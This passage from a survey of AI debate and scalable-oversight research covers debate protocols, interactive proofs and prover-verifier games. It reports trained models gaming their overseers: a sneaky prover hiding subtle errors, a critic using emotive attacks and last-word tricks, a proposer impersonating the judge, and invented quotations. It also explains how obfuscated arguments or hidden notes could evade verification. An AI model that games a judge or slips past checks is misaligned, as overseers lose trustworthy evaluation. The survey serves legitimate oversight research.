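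Bob's strategy also doesn't depend on what Alice does, and it takes far less computation. With 99 subclaims, the bound on Bob's size in prover-estimator debate would include a factor of 2²⁹⁷, or about 10⁸⁹. In the new protocol, he only has to pick a paper at random.

Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is true for Alice when she has a robust argument, because she can't do better than always winning. It is only approximately true for Bob, because if he knows which paper Alice has misrepresented, he will win a single debate more often by picking that paper than by sampling. Over a long series of debates, sampling already catches her almost every time, so this knowledge mainly saves time.

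Training should be simpler because a short program can play Bob, leaving only Alice to train. However, the reward for honesty is still small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice wins every debate, and a dishonest one may win 63 out of 64. Alice has to learn to be honest from this difference of about 1.6 percentage points.

Training on single debates can also teach a debater to exaggerate when the evidence is close. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If Alice honestly says 50, her argument is too sensitive and she loses. If she says 66, she passes the check with 16 false answers and wins a one-round debate 76% of the time. Her conclusion is true, but she has learned to overstate the evidence for it. Rewarding her only for winning 11 debates in a row would remove most of this incentive, since she would do so less than 5% of the time, but she would still have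 no honest way to win. The theorem's guarantee that honesty is the best policy covers only questions that have a robust argument, and Li and colleagues report no experiments that show how training would go.

### Arguments in which every step must hold

Many arguments hold only if all their subclaims are true. Each subclaim is then a sensitive block by itself, so Bob has to give each a weight of 1, and the sensitivity equals q, the number of subclaims. Sampling therefore does no better than checking lines at random for the 1,000-line function that Alice divided into ten blocks, as in prover-estimator debate.

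Splitting the argument into smaller pieces doesn't help. Suppose Alice defends a proof of 1,024 steps by repeatedly dividing it in half. Each round has a sensitivity of only 2 and passes the check easily, but the debate takes ten rounds, so Bob's guaranteed chance is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Any computation can be split in half this way, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, so a recursive argument always exists, but saving work requires a less sensitive one.

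An argument in which every leaf must be true can therefore have at most ρᵈ leaves. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the limit is 64 leaves, which allows short proofs but not long ones.

Alice's obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 is prime doesn't fit either. To show that the number has no factor up to its square root, she could use at most 64 intervals in a round, because an argument with more would fail the sensitivity check. Each interval would contain more than 10³⁰⁶ numbers, and no human could judge whether it contains a factor.

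An honest Alice who uses the same argument for a real 617-digit prime loses too, even though all her claims are true. To win, she would have to find another argument, such as a short certificate of primality that a computer can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a protocol has to reject both arguments because it can't tell them apart. But Alice needs only one robust argument, and training should push her towards it if she can find it.

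Showing that a long argument is wrong is much easier than showing that it contains no errors. If Alice claims that a proof contains an error and names the faulty step, the conclusion depends only on her answer about that step, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob will always pick the right subclaim. The same applies if she claims that a number is composite and names a factor.

### What no protocol can improve

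Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, sampling is close to optimal. Suppose each claim in a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Any method that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether Alice's answer is true or false, must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions about human judgment. For the three-round debate about papers with ε = 5%, this lower bound is 53 questions, and the protocol uses 174, about three times as many.

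Suppose Alice's claim is true and Bob and the judge ask ten questions about the leaves of her tree. We can construct a false claim that they will probably miss by picking 17 of the 66 supporting subclaims at random, then 17 of the 66 under each of those, and then doing the same in the last round. This selects 4,913 of the 287,496 leaves in Alice's favour, so each of those leaves has a 1 in 58.5 chance of being selected. On average, at most 10/58.5, or 0.17, of the ten questions will concern a selected leaf. Therefore, for at least one selection, the probability that any of the questions concerns a selected leaf is at most 17%.

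If people would reject exactly those leaves, Alice's conclusion is false, but she behaves as she did when it was true. Unless one of the ten questions touches a selected leaf, Bob and the judge see the same debate in both cases and reach the same verdict. They can therefore accept the true claim at most 17 percentage points more often than the false one. For other rules, the proof uses the weights w_B to choose the leaves. Li and colleagues note that the ρᵈ bound also follows from earlier results on the fractional block sensitivity of nested functions.

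The result depends on several assumptions:

- Human judgment is a black box. Bob and the judge can learn what a person would say about a leaf only by asking.
- Every leaf is a different question. If all 99 subclaims asked the same thing, a single question would settle them.
- Alice can use any strategy, with no limit on her computing power.
- The tree is fixed. Bob and the judge can see all of it and work together honestly, which only makes their job easier.

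The bound counts both the questions a person answers and Bob's predictions of human judgment, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where Bob has to check every leaf. The theorem limits how much total work a protocol can save, which matters most when the tree is too large for any debater to go through.

The theorem applies to a given tree, although Li and colleagues describe it in their introduction as a bound for the best breakdown of a question. Alice could still find a completely different argument with lower sensitivity, such as the primality certificate.

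They close by considering two ways around the limit. One is to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. In the proof, the errors lie where Bob is least likely to look, and a real Alice might not know how to put them there. The other is to stop treating human judgment as a black box. They consider doing this fully implausible, since it would require something like reading the code that implements a person's judgment, but they leave open whether a more modest change could help.

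The first approach is close to a protocol that Barnes hoped for in her comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. That protocol could determine whether the debaters would have found a flaw. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because a Bob who understands the subject can learn about a leaf without asking. Barnes added that even such a protocol would miss things that models know but can't support with any argument a human could understand.

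### Should a judge distrust delicate arguments?

Li and colleagues defend the restriction as reasonable because "one should be very suspicious of any argument that is highly sensitive" to single pieces of evidence while relying on fuzzy human judgments. If an argument needs 99 judgments to be correct and people get each one right 99% of the time, all 99 will be correct only 37% of the time. A majority of 66 supporting papers is much safer. Even if people wrongly count 10% of supporting papers, the chance of 17 or more errors among the 66 is about one in 5,000. Both calculations assume that errors are independent.

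This is a good reason to reject long, delicate arguments about whether a policy works or a historical claim is true. It is a weaker reason in mathematics and programming, where each step can be precise and the conclusion depends on all of them. A judge can't make a proof more reliable by asking whether most of its steps are correct, because a single mistake, such as the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn mathematics papers, can invalidate it.

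Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope these two kinds of claim can be separated. Debaters would write mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. This seems sensible for pure mathematics, though someone would still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. The approach seems less clearly suited to software, because people often can't say precisely what a program should do.

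For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply tests. A reviewer who can't find a bug by reading may still know roughly where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Even if Bob doubts each test individually, many of them together can be convincing. But tests can give robust evidence only for the weaker claim that a program usually works, while a security review is meant to determine whether it ever fails. If one input in a million triggers a bug, 99 random tests will miss it 99.99% of the time.

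Li and colleagues' example has the same difficulty. A majority vote can settle whether the literature supports a statistical assumption. But the agent also made many decisions in its analysis, and a single improper one, such as choosing the most surprising of hundreds of subgroups after seeing the results, could invalidate the paper. The claim that the agent made no improper decision depends on every decision, so if there were 200, the sensitivity would be 200.

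Barnes argued in the same discussion that compactness matters as well as stability, and that the two trade off against each other. Both matter because they affect how quickly the judge gets evidence about which debater is lying. Li and colleagues quantify this with a bound, under which each debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. A delicate argument with 50 steps is therefore easy to check, while one with a billion steps is practically impossible to check. In practice, the restriction matters only for arguments that are both long and delicate, and nobody has measured how many important questions can be answered only by such arguments.

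Irving added a third requirement, that Alice be able to answer her own subclaims. Without it, one could rewrite a problem in terms of polynomials, much as the proof of the single-prover theorem for PSPACE does, and produce plenty of independent evidence for any true claim. The argument would be robust, but Alice might not be able to answer the new subclaims.

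## Proof systems with one prover

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob doesn't need to know the subject, so the judge could do his job, and Alice would be the only AI system involved. Complexity theorists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s. They call Alice the prover, the judge the verifier, and their exchange an interactive proof. An interactive proof, like a debate protocol, has to be complete and sound. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

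### Random points instead of an opponent

The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check the total of an enormous list of numbers without adding them up. Suppose the question is how many of the four combinations of truth values for x and y make "x or y" true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the statement becomes the polynomial

g(x, y) = x + y − xy

and the answer is g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Alice claims that it is 4.

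1. The verifier asks Alice to add up over y only and to leave x as a letter. The true result is g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, but Alice needs 4, so she sends a false formula, such as 2x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that her formula's two values add up to 4. It then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 3, and substitutes it for x. Alice's formula gives 7, while the true one would have given 4.
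3. The verifier asks for g(3, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 3 − 2y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 4. Alice now needs 7, so she sends 3 + y.
4. The verifier substitutes another random number for y, say 5, and Alice's formula gives 8. The verifier works out g(3, 5) = 3 + 5 − 15 = −7 and rejects her claim.

Alice could have avoided detection only by luck. Her line 2x + 1 meets the true line x + 1 only at x = 0, so if the verifier had drawn 0, she would have had a true claim to defend from then on. The chance of this is 1 in 101. She gets a similar chance in the next round, so her lie goes undetected less than 2% of the time. If the verifier draws from 10¹⁸ numbers, her lie goes undetected about twice in 10¹⁸ attempts.

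With 100 variables, the list has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds and the verifier evaluates the polynomial at a single point. Longer formulas produce curves instead of straight lines. Two different curves of degree d can meet at up to d points, so the verifier must choose its random numbers from a larger range. PSPACE questions also contain ∀ quantifiers, which become multiplications and would quickly make the degree very large. Extra rounds keep the degree low by replacing x² with x, which doesn't change the value when x is 0 or 1.

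Obfuscated arguments can't arise in this protocol. In a debate over a count of primes, Alice can split the count in half and put her whole error in one half, and Bob has to know which half is wrong. Here, a false polynomial is wrong at almost every point, so the verifier finds the error without knowing any of the true sums.

The honest prover has to do much more work. To send the first formula in the 100-variable case, Alice has to add up about 10³⁰ terms. She also won't have learned shortcuts in training for questions such as what the total would be if x were 3. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later designed interactive proofs in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time, for computations made up of a limited number of layers of simple operations. The verifier's running time in these proofs grows with the input length and the number of layers.

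### Why the verifier needs a formula

In the last step, the verifier calculated g(3, 5) from the formula for "x or y". Suppose instead that x and y are the two binary digits of a study's number, and g is 1 if a person accepts that study and 0 otherwise. Alice claims that the person accepts all four studies, but the person accepts only three. The verifier can still run the first rounds, but it can't ask the person for g(3, 5), because no study has that number.

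The verifier could assign a value to that point using the multilinear extension, which Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, define as the only polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that matches the given values at every combination of zeros and ones. Here it gives

g(3, 5) = 8·g(0,0) − 10·g(0,1) − 12·g(1,0) + 15·g(1,1).

If a person rejects the first study and accepts the others, the result is −7, as before. But the result depends on all four answers, so the verifier has to ask about every study, which the proof was meant to avoid. With a million studies, it would have to ask a million questions. An explicit formula would let the verifier compute the result without asking about every study, but human judgment has no such formula, which is why IP = PSPACE does not relativise.

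The theorem still holds if a source the verifier trusts can give the value of the extension at any point. Complexity theorists call this property algebrizing. A database owner could provide such values, but a person can't say whether they accept study (3, 5).

A cleverer protocol won't remove this limit altogether. Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proof with an efficient verifier works for every computation that consults a black box. The difficult cases are computations whose result depends on every answer from the black box, so the verifier has to check them all.

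### Sampling the judgments

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computations to ε-robust oracle circuits. An oracle circuit represents a task as a network of simple logical operations, some of which query the oracle. It is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose a plan has a million questions for people to answer and is 1% robust. If Alice claims a false result and her working follows from the answers she reports, more than 10,000 of those answers must be false. A verifier who checks 200 of them at random has at most about a 13% chance of missing all the false ones.

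Alice must not be able to change her answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. In the version with the least work for the verifier, cryptography prevents this:

1. Alice runs the plan and lists every question and answer.
2. She sends a hash of the list, a short code that commits her to its contents.
3. She uses a general-purpose method, Kilian's protocol, to prove that the list matches the hash and that the plan returns her result when it uses these answers.
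4. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries. Alice reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

The guarantee holds only against provers that lack the computing power to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against any prover, but the verifier's work grows with the length of the plan. When later questions depend on earlier answers, these versions also need a separate proof for each level of dependence.

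An obfuscated argument can't succeed here either. Every entry in Alice's list is a question that a person can answer, and a false result requires so many wrong entries that random checks will find one. As in the protocol by Li and colleagues, this requirement excludes arguments where a single mistake changes the conclusion.

The two protocols still differ. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and at most 49 really do, a verifier who samples from all 99 finds a false answer at least 17% of the time. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Bob finds one at least 26% of the time, because he ignores the 33 papers that can't help him. Li and colleagues describe robustness as the special case of their sensitivity condition in which all subclaims have equal weight. Their protocol also lets Alice choose how to break down a claim as the debate proceeds, while the circuit has to be fixed at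 the start.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual raters' mistakes but doesn't make a fragile argument easy to check. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgments all being right, and 99 people are asked about each one. Even if everybody agrees, changing 50 of the 99,000 answers is enough to overturn one judgment and therefore the conclusion. The plan is only about 0.05% robust, and the verifier has to check about 4,000 answers, four times the number of judgments.

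Their other result assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, instead of assuming robustness. Alice commits to one polynomial encoding her questions and another encoding the answers. The verifier picks a random point and asks the oracle a single question to check that the two polynomials match there. As in sum-check, a false polynomial is unlikely to pass. Any database has a low-degree version, but the four studies show that calculating one of its values can require reading the whole database, so the verifier needs a trusted party to do this. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

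Unlike debate, these protocols don't have to assume an honest opponent. But the verifier still needs a full description of the computation, as in doubly-efficient debate. Chen and colleagues' list of open problems includes tasks that nobody knows how to describe, and they also leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

### Rewinding the prover

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptography by having the verifier save the prover's state and restore it later, so that the prover has no memory of what happened in between. An overseer can do this to an AI system but not to an outside company. Cross-examination uses copies of Alice in much the same way.

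Alice runs the plan and encodes the full record of the computation in an error-correcting code, but she doesn't send it. The verifier asks her for one position in the encoded record, resets her to the moment she finished writing it, and asks for another. Since no answer can depend on any other question, her answers behave as if she were reading them from a fixed text. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues say it is unclear whether relying on cryptography is prudent for scalable oversight. They point to recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would, if correct, undermine assumptions cryptographers have long relied on.

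The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. This is easy to prevent for a model that only answers questions, but much harder for an agent that can write files or use a network.

The table lists the number of questions up to constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Requirement | Questions to the oracle | Provers it works against |
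|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive proofs, no cryptography | robust circuit | d/ε | any |
| Hash and sample | robust circuit | 1/ε | polynomial-time |
| Random point | low-degree oracle | 1 | polynomial-time |
| Rewinding | circuit robust on the given input | 1/ε | any that the verifier can fully rewind |

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that sees only six pixels, like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Each circuit ran the classifier on many random selections of pixels from one image and checked whether a majority of its guesses favoured a given digit. The circuits contained from 256 to 67 million questions to the oracle, and the verifier needed a median of about 76. The verifier was faster than the direct computation for circuits with more than about seven million questions, and took an eighth of the time for the largest one.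 The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

This shows that the protocol works in practice, but the task was easy enough that the verifier probably didn't need a prover. The majority was lopsided, so the verifier could probably have found which way it leaned by showing the classifier a few hundred random selections itself. The protocol should be more useful for computations that do something more complicated with the answers than count them.

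### When the judge can run Bob

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study whether an AI system can prove that its output is correct without revealing confidential data. In one example, a company wants to convince a partner that its secret drug molecule passes a set of laboratory tests. With a zero-knowledge proof, the partner would learn only that the claim is true.

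Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general when the check depends on an oracle, here the laboratory. Suppose no molecule passes every test. Alice picks one anyway and behaves as an honest company would if that molecule had passed. A verifier who never tests the molecule sees the same messages and laboratory results in both situations, so it must accept a false claim or reject a true one. To tell the situations apart, the verifier has to submit the molecule to the laboratory, which requires knowing its secret structure. The proof models the test results as random, so real chemistry may leave more room for privacy.

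They extend the result to debate by turning a debate into a proof with one prover. The verifier runs the honest Bob as part of its own program, passes Alice's messages to him, sends back his replies, and then applies the judge's rule. Alice can beat any Bob, including this one, if her claim is true, and the honest Bob defeats her if it is false. The new verifier makes as many oracle queries as Bob and the judge together, and its running time is roughly the sum of theirs.

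This matters for the argument that debate needs two debaters. If honest Bob is an efficient program that the judge can run and trust, the second debater reduces the judge's work but doesn't extend what the judge can decide in polynomial time. In the doubly-efficient debate about eight studies, Bob predicts eight human judgments and the judge asks one question. A judge who also ran Bob's program would consult human judgment nine times, once more than by asking about each study directly.

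In practice, Bob's predictions come from a language model and take almost no compute, so a verifier could make them with its own language model. But it would have to trust that model. In a debate, the judge can use Bob's objections without trusting him, because the judge checks the one step he points to. The judge does need Bob to look hard enough for errors, and the reward for winning is supposed to ensure this.

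How much the second debater matters depends on the protocol:

- In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the judge can take over Bob's role at little cost when the sensitivity is easy to calculate, so a second AI system is mostly a convenience.
- In the 2018 protocol, Bob has unlimited computing power, and no practical judge could run him.
- In prover-estimator debate, each strategy of Alice's has its own winning Bob. The argument by Chiesa and colleagues requires a single Bob who defeats every dishonest Alice, so it doesn't apply.

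A second AI system is therefore most useful when finding a flaw takes expertise that nobody can write down as a program. The protocols with the strongest guarantees mostly don't cover such cases.

Chiesa and colleagues also propose an alternative that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. The oracle cryptographically signs each answer. Alice then proves that she holds a signed record leading to her conclusion, without showing the record, and the verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle about the case. If the oracle is a physician, this protects the patient's privacy but saves little of the physician's time, because the physician has to make and sign every judgment in the record. In doubly-efficient debate, the AI systems predict most of these judgments.

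### Training a prover and a verifier

Researchers have also tried to train a verifier to learn its own checking procedure. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between two neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns one when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is right.

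The order of play matters. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information to reject false claims. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every equilibrium is a complete and sound way of checking proofs. If both choose at the same time, there are also bad equilibria, such as one where the verifier ignores the prover.

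In one test, the prover saw a whole 10 by 10 pixel image and told the verifier, which could look at only part of it, where to find a blue plus sign. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover, or the messages themselves, to fool it. The verifier still rejected essentially all false claims, while one that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them. Obfuscation wasn't possible because the verifier could check the place the prover named for a plus sign. Anil and colleagues warn that false proofs the verifier would accept might still exist but be hard to find.

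Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to school mathematics problems with known answers. They used models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
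2. The prover learned two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earned one for incorrect solutions that did.

Without the game, training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions hard to read. The prover solved each problem in several ways, and late in training the text was largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Contractors with 45 seconds to check each solution could reliably judge the starting model's work. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's work, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

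As the game went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. By the end they were as accurate as they had been with the starting model, and the prover solved substantially more problems than that model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In a pilot study that they describe as flawed, contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which became fewer and subtler.

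The sneaky solutions weren't obfuscated arguments. When GPT-4 scored them piece by piece, at least one piece still got a very low score, and a short school problem leaves little room to hide an error. The verifier also scores whole solutions, based on examples with known answers, so it can learn to distrust a kind of argument without locating the mistake. This might work against obfuscated arguments if they looked different from honest ones, but Barnes and Christiano found no reliable difference. It also requires known answers, which are missing for the questions that make oversight difficult.

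The method needed a verifier smaller than the prover, but not too much smaller. When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose output was hard to read. When the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested reducing the legibility tax by separating the model's own reasoning from the proof it presents. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses this tax. In its baseline game, one prover must both solve the problem and explain every step without logical leaps.

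Another option is to train the prover against a fixed verifier already known to be sound. Guan and colleagues describe work by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, who train models to give an answer with an interactive proof that it is correct. Such a verifier accepts an obfuscated argument only by rare chance, but the method is limited to computations that already have an interactive proof, which excludes most questions of human judgment.

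*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) places these games in a common framework, adds new protocols with one or more provers, and tests them on two tasks. In the simpler task, the networks have to work out whether two graphs, each a set of points joined by lines, are the same apart from the labels on their points. In a classic interactive proof that two graphs differ, the verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are the same, the prover can only guess, and it passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. Obfuscation can't help the prover because the verifier already knows the answer to every question it asks.

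The other task is code validation with large language models, where the verifier usually has no such questions. If a program contains a bug that neither model can find, the prover may sincerely claim that the program is correct, and further questions can't reveal the bug.

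## Debates between language models

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters already play well and that any mistakes the judge makes are rare and random. Experiments have to show whether training produces such debaters, whether a debater can learn to exploit the judge, and whether models trained on debates start using obfuscated arguments. Most of the useful evidence dates from 2026, and almost all of it is about training and the judge.

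### Debates over hidden text

In the early tests, the debaters had information the judge couldn't see. In the 2018 digit game, for example, the players saw the whole image and the judge saw only the pixels they uncovered. When Irving and colleagues ran the game with four pixels instead of six, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Later tests used stories instead of images. The QuALITY dataset contains multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters read the story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly help the judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had more success a year later with longer debates between hired members of New York University's debate team. According to a talk about the project, *Adversarial Scalable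 Oversight for Truthfulness*, the judges eventually answered about 84% of questions correctly, about ten points more than with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. But even after months of practice, the judges were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

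By 2024 the models had improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found that debates between models raised accuracy on QuALITY from 48% to 76% when weaker models judged, and from 60% to 88% when people did. Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks the same year. They found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

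These results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, which Bob cannot rebut by quoting a text. When the debaters' advantage over the judge is access to a text, Bob can usually settle a dispute by quoting it. According to the talk, a long enough debate would end up quoting the whole story to the judge.

Researchers also began to train the debaters. In an early experiment described in the talk, two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one essay defending an assigned answer, and another copy judged. Training improved the debaters by about 100 Elo points, enough to beat an untrained copy in about 64% of debates. The judge's accuracy also rose, even though the debater defending the wrong answer had become more persuasive too. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported that debate training raised the judge's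 accuracy by four percentage points, with no such gain for consultancy.

In both experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. The results therefore show whether a judge can pick the right side, but not whether training teaches a model to choose the right answer itself, which is the purpose of debate.

### Training a model to propose answers

In the 2026 experiments, Alice proposes a solution of her choice to a problem, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Alice is rewarded if the judge accepts the solution, and Bob is rewarded if the judge rejects it.

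In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) ran this game on competition mathematics, with a 30-billion-parameter model as both debaters and an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. For comparison, they also trained the proposer without a critic, which they expected to work worst, and against the true answers, which they expected to work best. With the weak judge, debate performed better than the first method and worse than the second, and the proposer's accuracy rose during training. With a judge as strong as the debaters, all the methods performed about equally well, because that judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

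Meanwhile, after about 50 training steps in the longer version of the game, the weak judge began rejecting more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version, he would first agree that the solution looked correct, then call it wrong in his last message, when Alice could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward Bob for a rejection and give him the last word.

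In the theorems' terms, this is a failure of completeness, but Alice's accuracy can still improve. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions lose, but they are still four times as likely to win as wrong ones, so training favours them. Training stops favouring them only if Bob's tricks work equally well against correct and wrong solutions.

The evidence for a gain is preliminary. Wells and colleagues ran each method with only one random seed, and they spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

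*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, with harder problems and a more capable model. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the model in training soon did better than that. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers, or two percentage points. The accuracy with a critic also lasted, which matters more because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

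The transcripts show that without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob took part, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

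In preliminary runs, however, Bob learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. He wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers solved this by limiting his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They now expect debate training to end with the players exploiting the judge unless the rules restrain them. But the word limit can hurt an honest Bob, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

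Prompting Bob to be honest by confirming correct solutions didn't help. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and he ended up behaving the same way as a Bob prompted to argue against every solution. The accompanying post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares him to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view Bob is allowed to lie, because only Alice's answer reaches users. But the post also concedes that his capital letters and talk of "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaws don't inspire confidence. The comparison holds only if his arguments are more convincing when there really is a flaw.

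The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge was easier to fool, but letting Alice reply to Bob nearly restored the accuracy that the stronger judge achieved without a reply. In the debates, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice responded with accusations and bold text. At least in mathematics, more debate can apparently make up for a weaker judge even when neither side argues honestly.

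This game also differs from the one in the theorems because the judge rules on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning. If Bob finds a false step, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is right anyway, whereas in a recursive debate the false step would decide the outcome. The researchers note that this loses some of the theoretical advantage.

### Can a critic learn to tell the truth?

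The DeepMind researchers tested whether training Bob on solutions with known answers would improve his performance. He became good at saying whether a solution was correct when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the true verdict. He could recognise correct solutions, so the difficulty was persuading a judge that was either hard to sway or too inconsistent to learn from.

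Another approach is to check the critic. In 2025, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and list their faults. Such a model can give the right grade but invent the faults, so they added a second model to check whether the faults were real. On their measure, the quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades remained just as accurate. This is close to the original idea of debate, in which each side can object to the other's objections. But the training started from proofs that human experts had graded, and expert grades are hardest to get for the questions where oversight is most difficult.

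It is also unclear how much training Bob needs. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) studies this without training either model. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which takes about 52,500 model calls and costs $500 per problem. A weaker model scored every exchange. Picking the best-scoring of ten solutions, for example, imitates an Alice trained to please the judge, and picking the most damaging critique imitates a trained Bob.

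Selecting Alice's solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate on some tasks, including programming problems. Adding an unselected critique reduced this loss of accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no significant difference. Allowing a reply helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest the opposite, since debates against a critic that never trained did no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of ten solutions optimizes only weakly against a fixed critic, while thousands of training steps let Alice learn its habits. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its problems may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and it used only 28 of them in its main comparison. Its method can't reveal tricks that work across many problems, such as Bob's emotive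 language in the training runs.

### Judges with exploitable habits

Debate helps only when the judge is capable enough to follow the arguments but not so capable that it doesn't need them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain ability level. Debate helped, for example, when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Claude Opus 4.5 judged. In a later comparison of the literature, the DeepMind researchers add that debate without training helped in this work only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

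In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They had models of different strengths play four oversight games, including debate, and fitted curves to the results. From the curves they calculated the chance that a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model, could bridge a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger side would normally win ten games out of eleven. The chance was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games.

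In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people and models as judges. They picked ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text. They designed the experiments so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject.

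People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy. This is good evidence that debate can correct a false belief, though 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels of people who used weighted voting did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%, but larger panels didn't help the models. When similar models discussed a question, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority, even when the correct models had been more confident.

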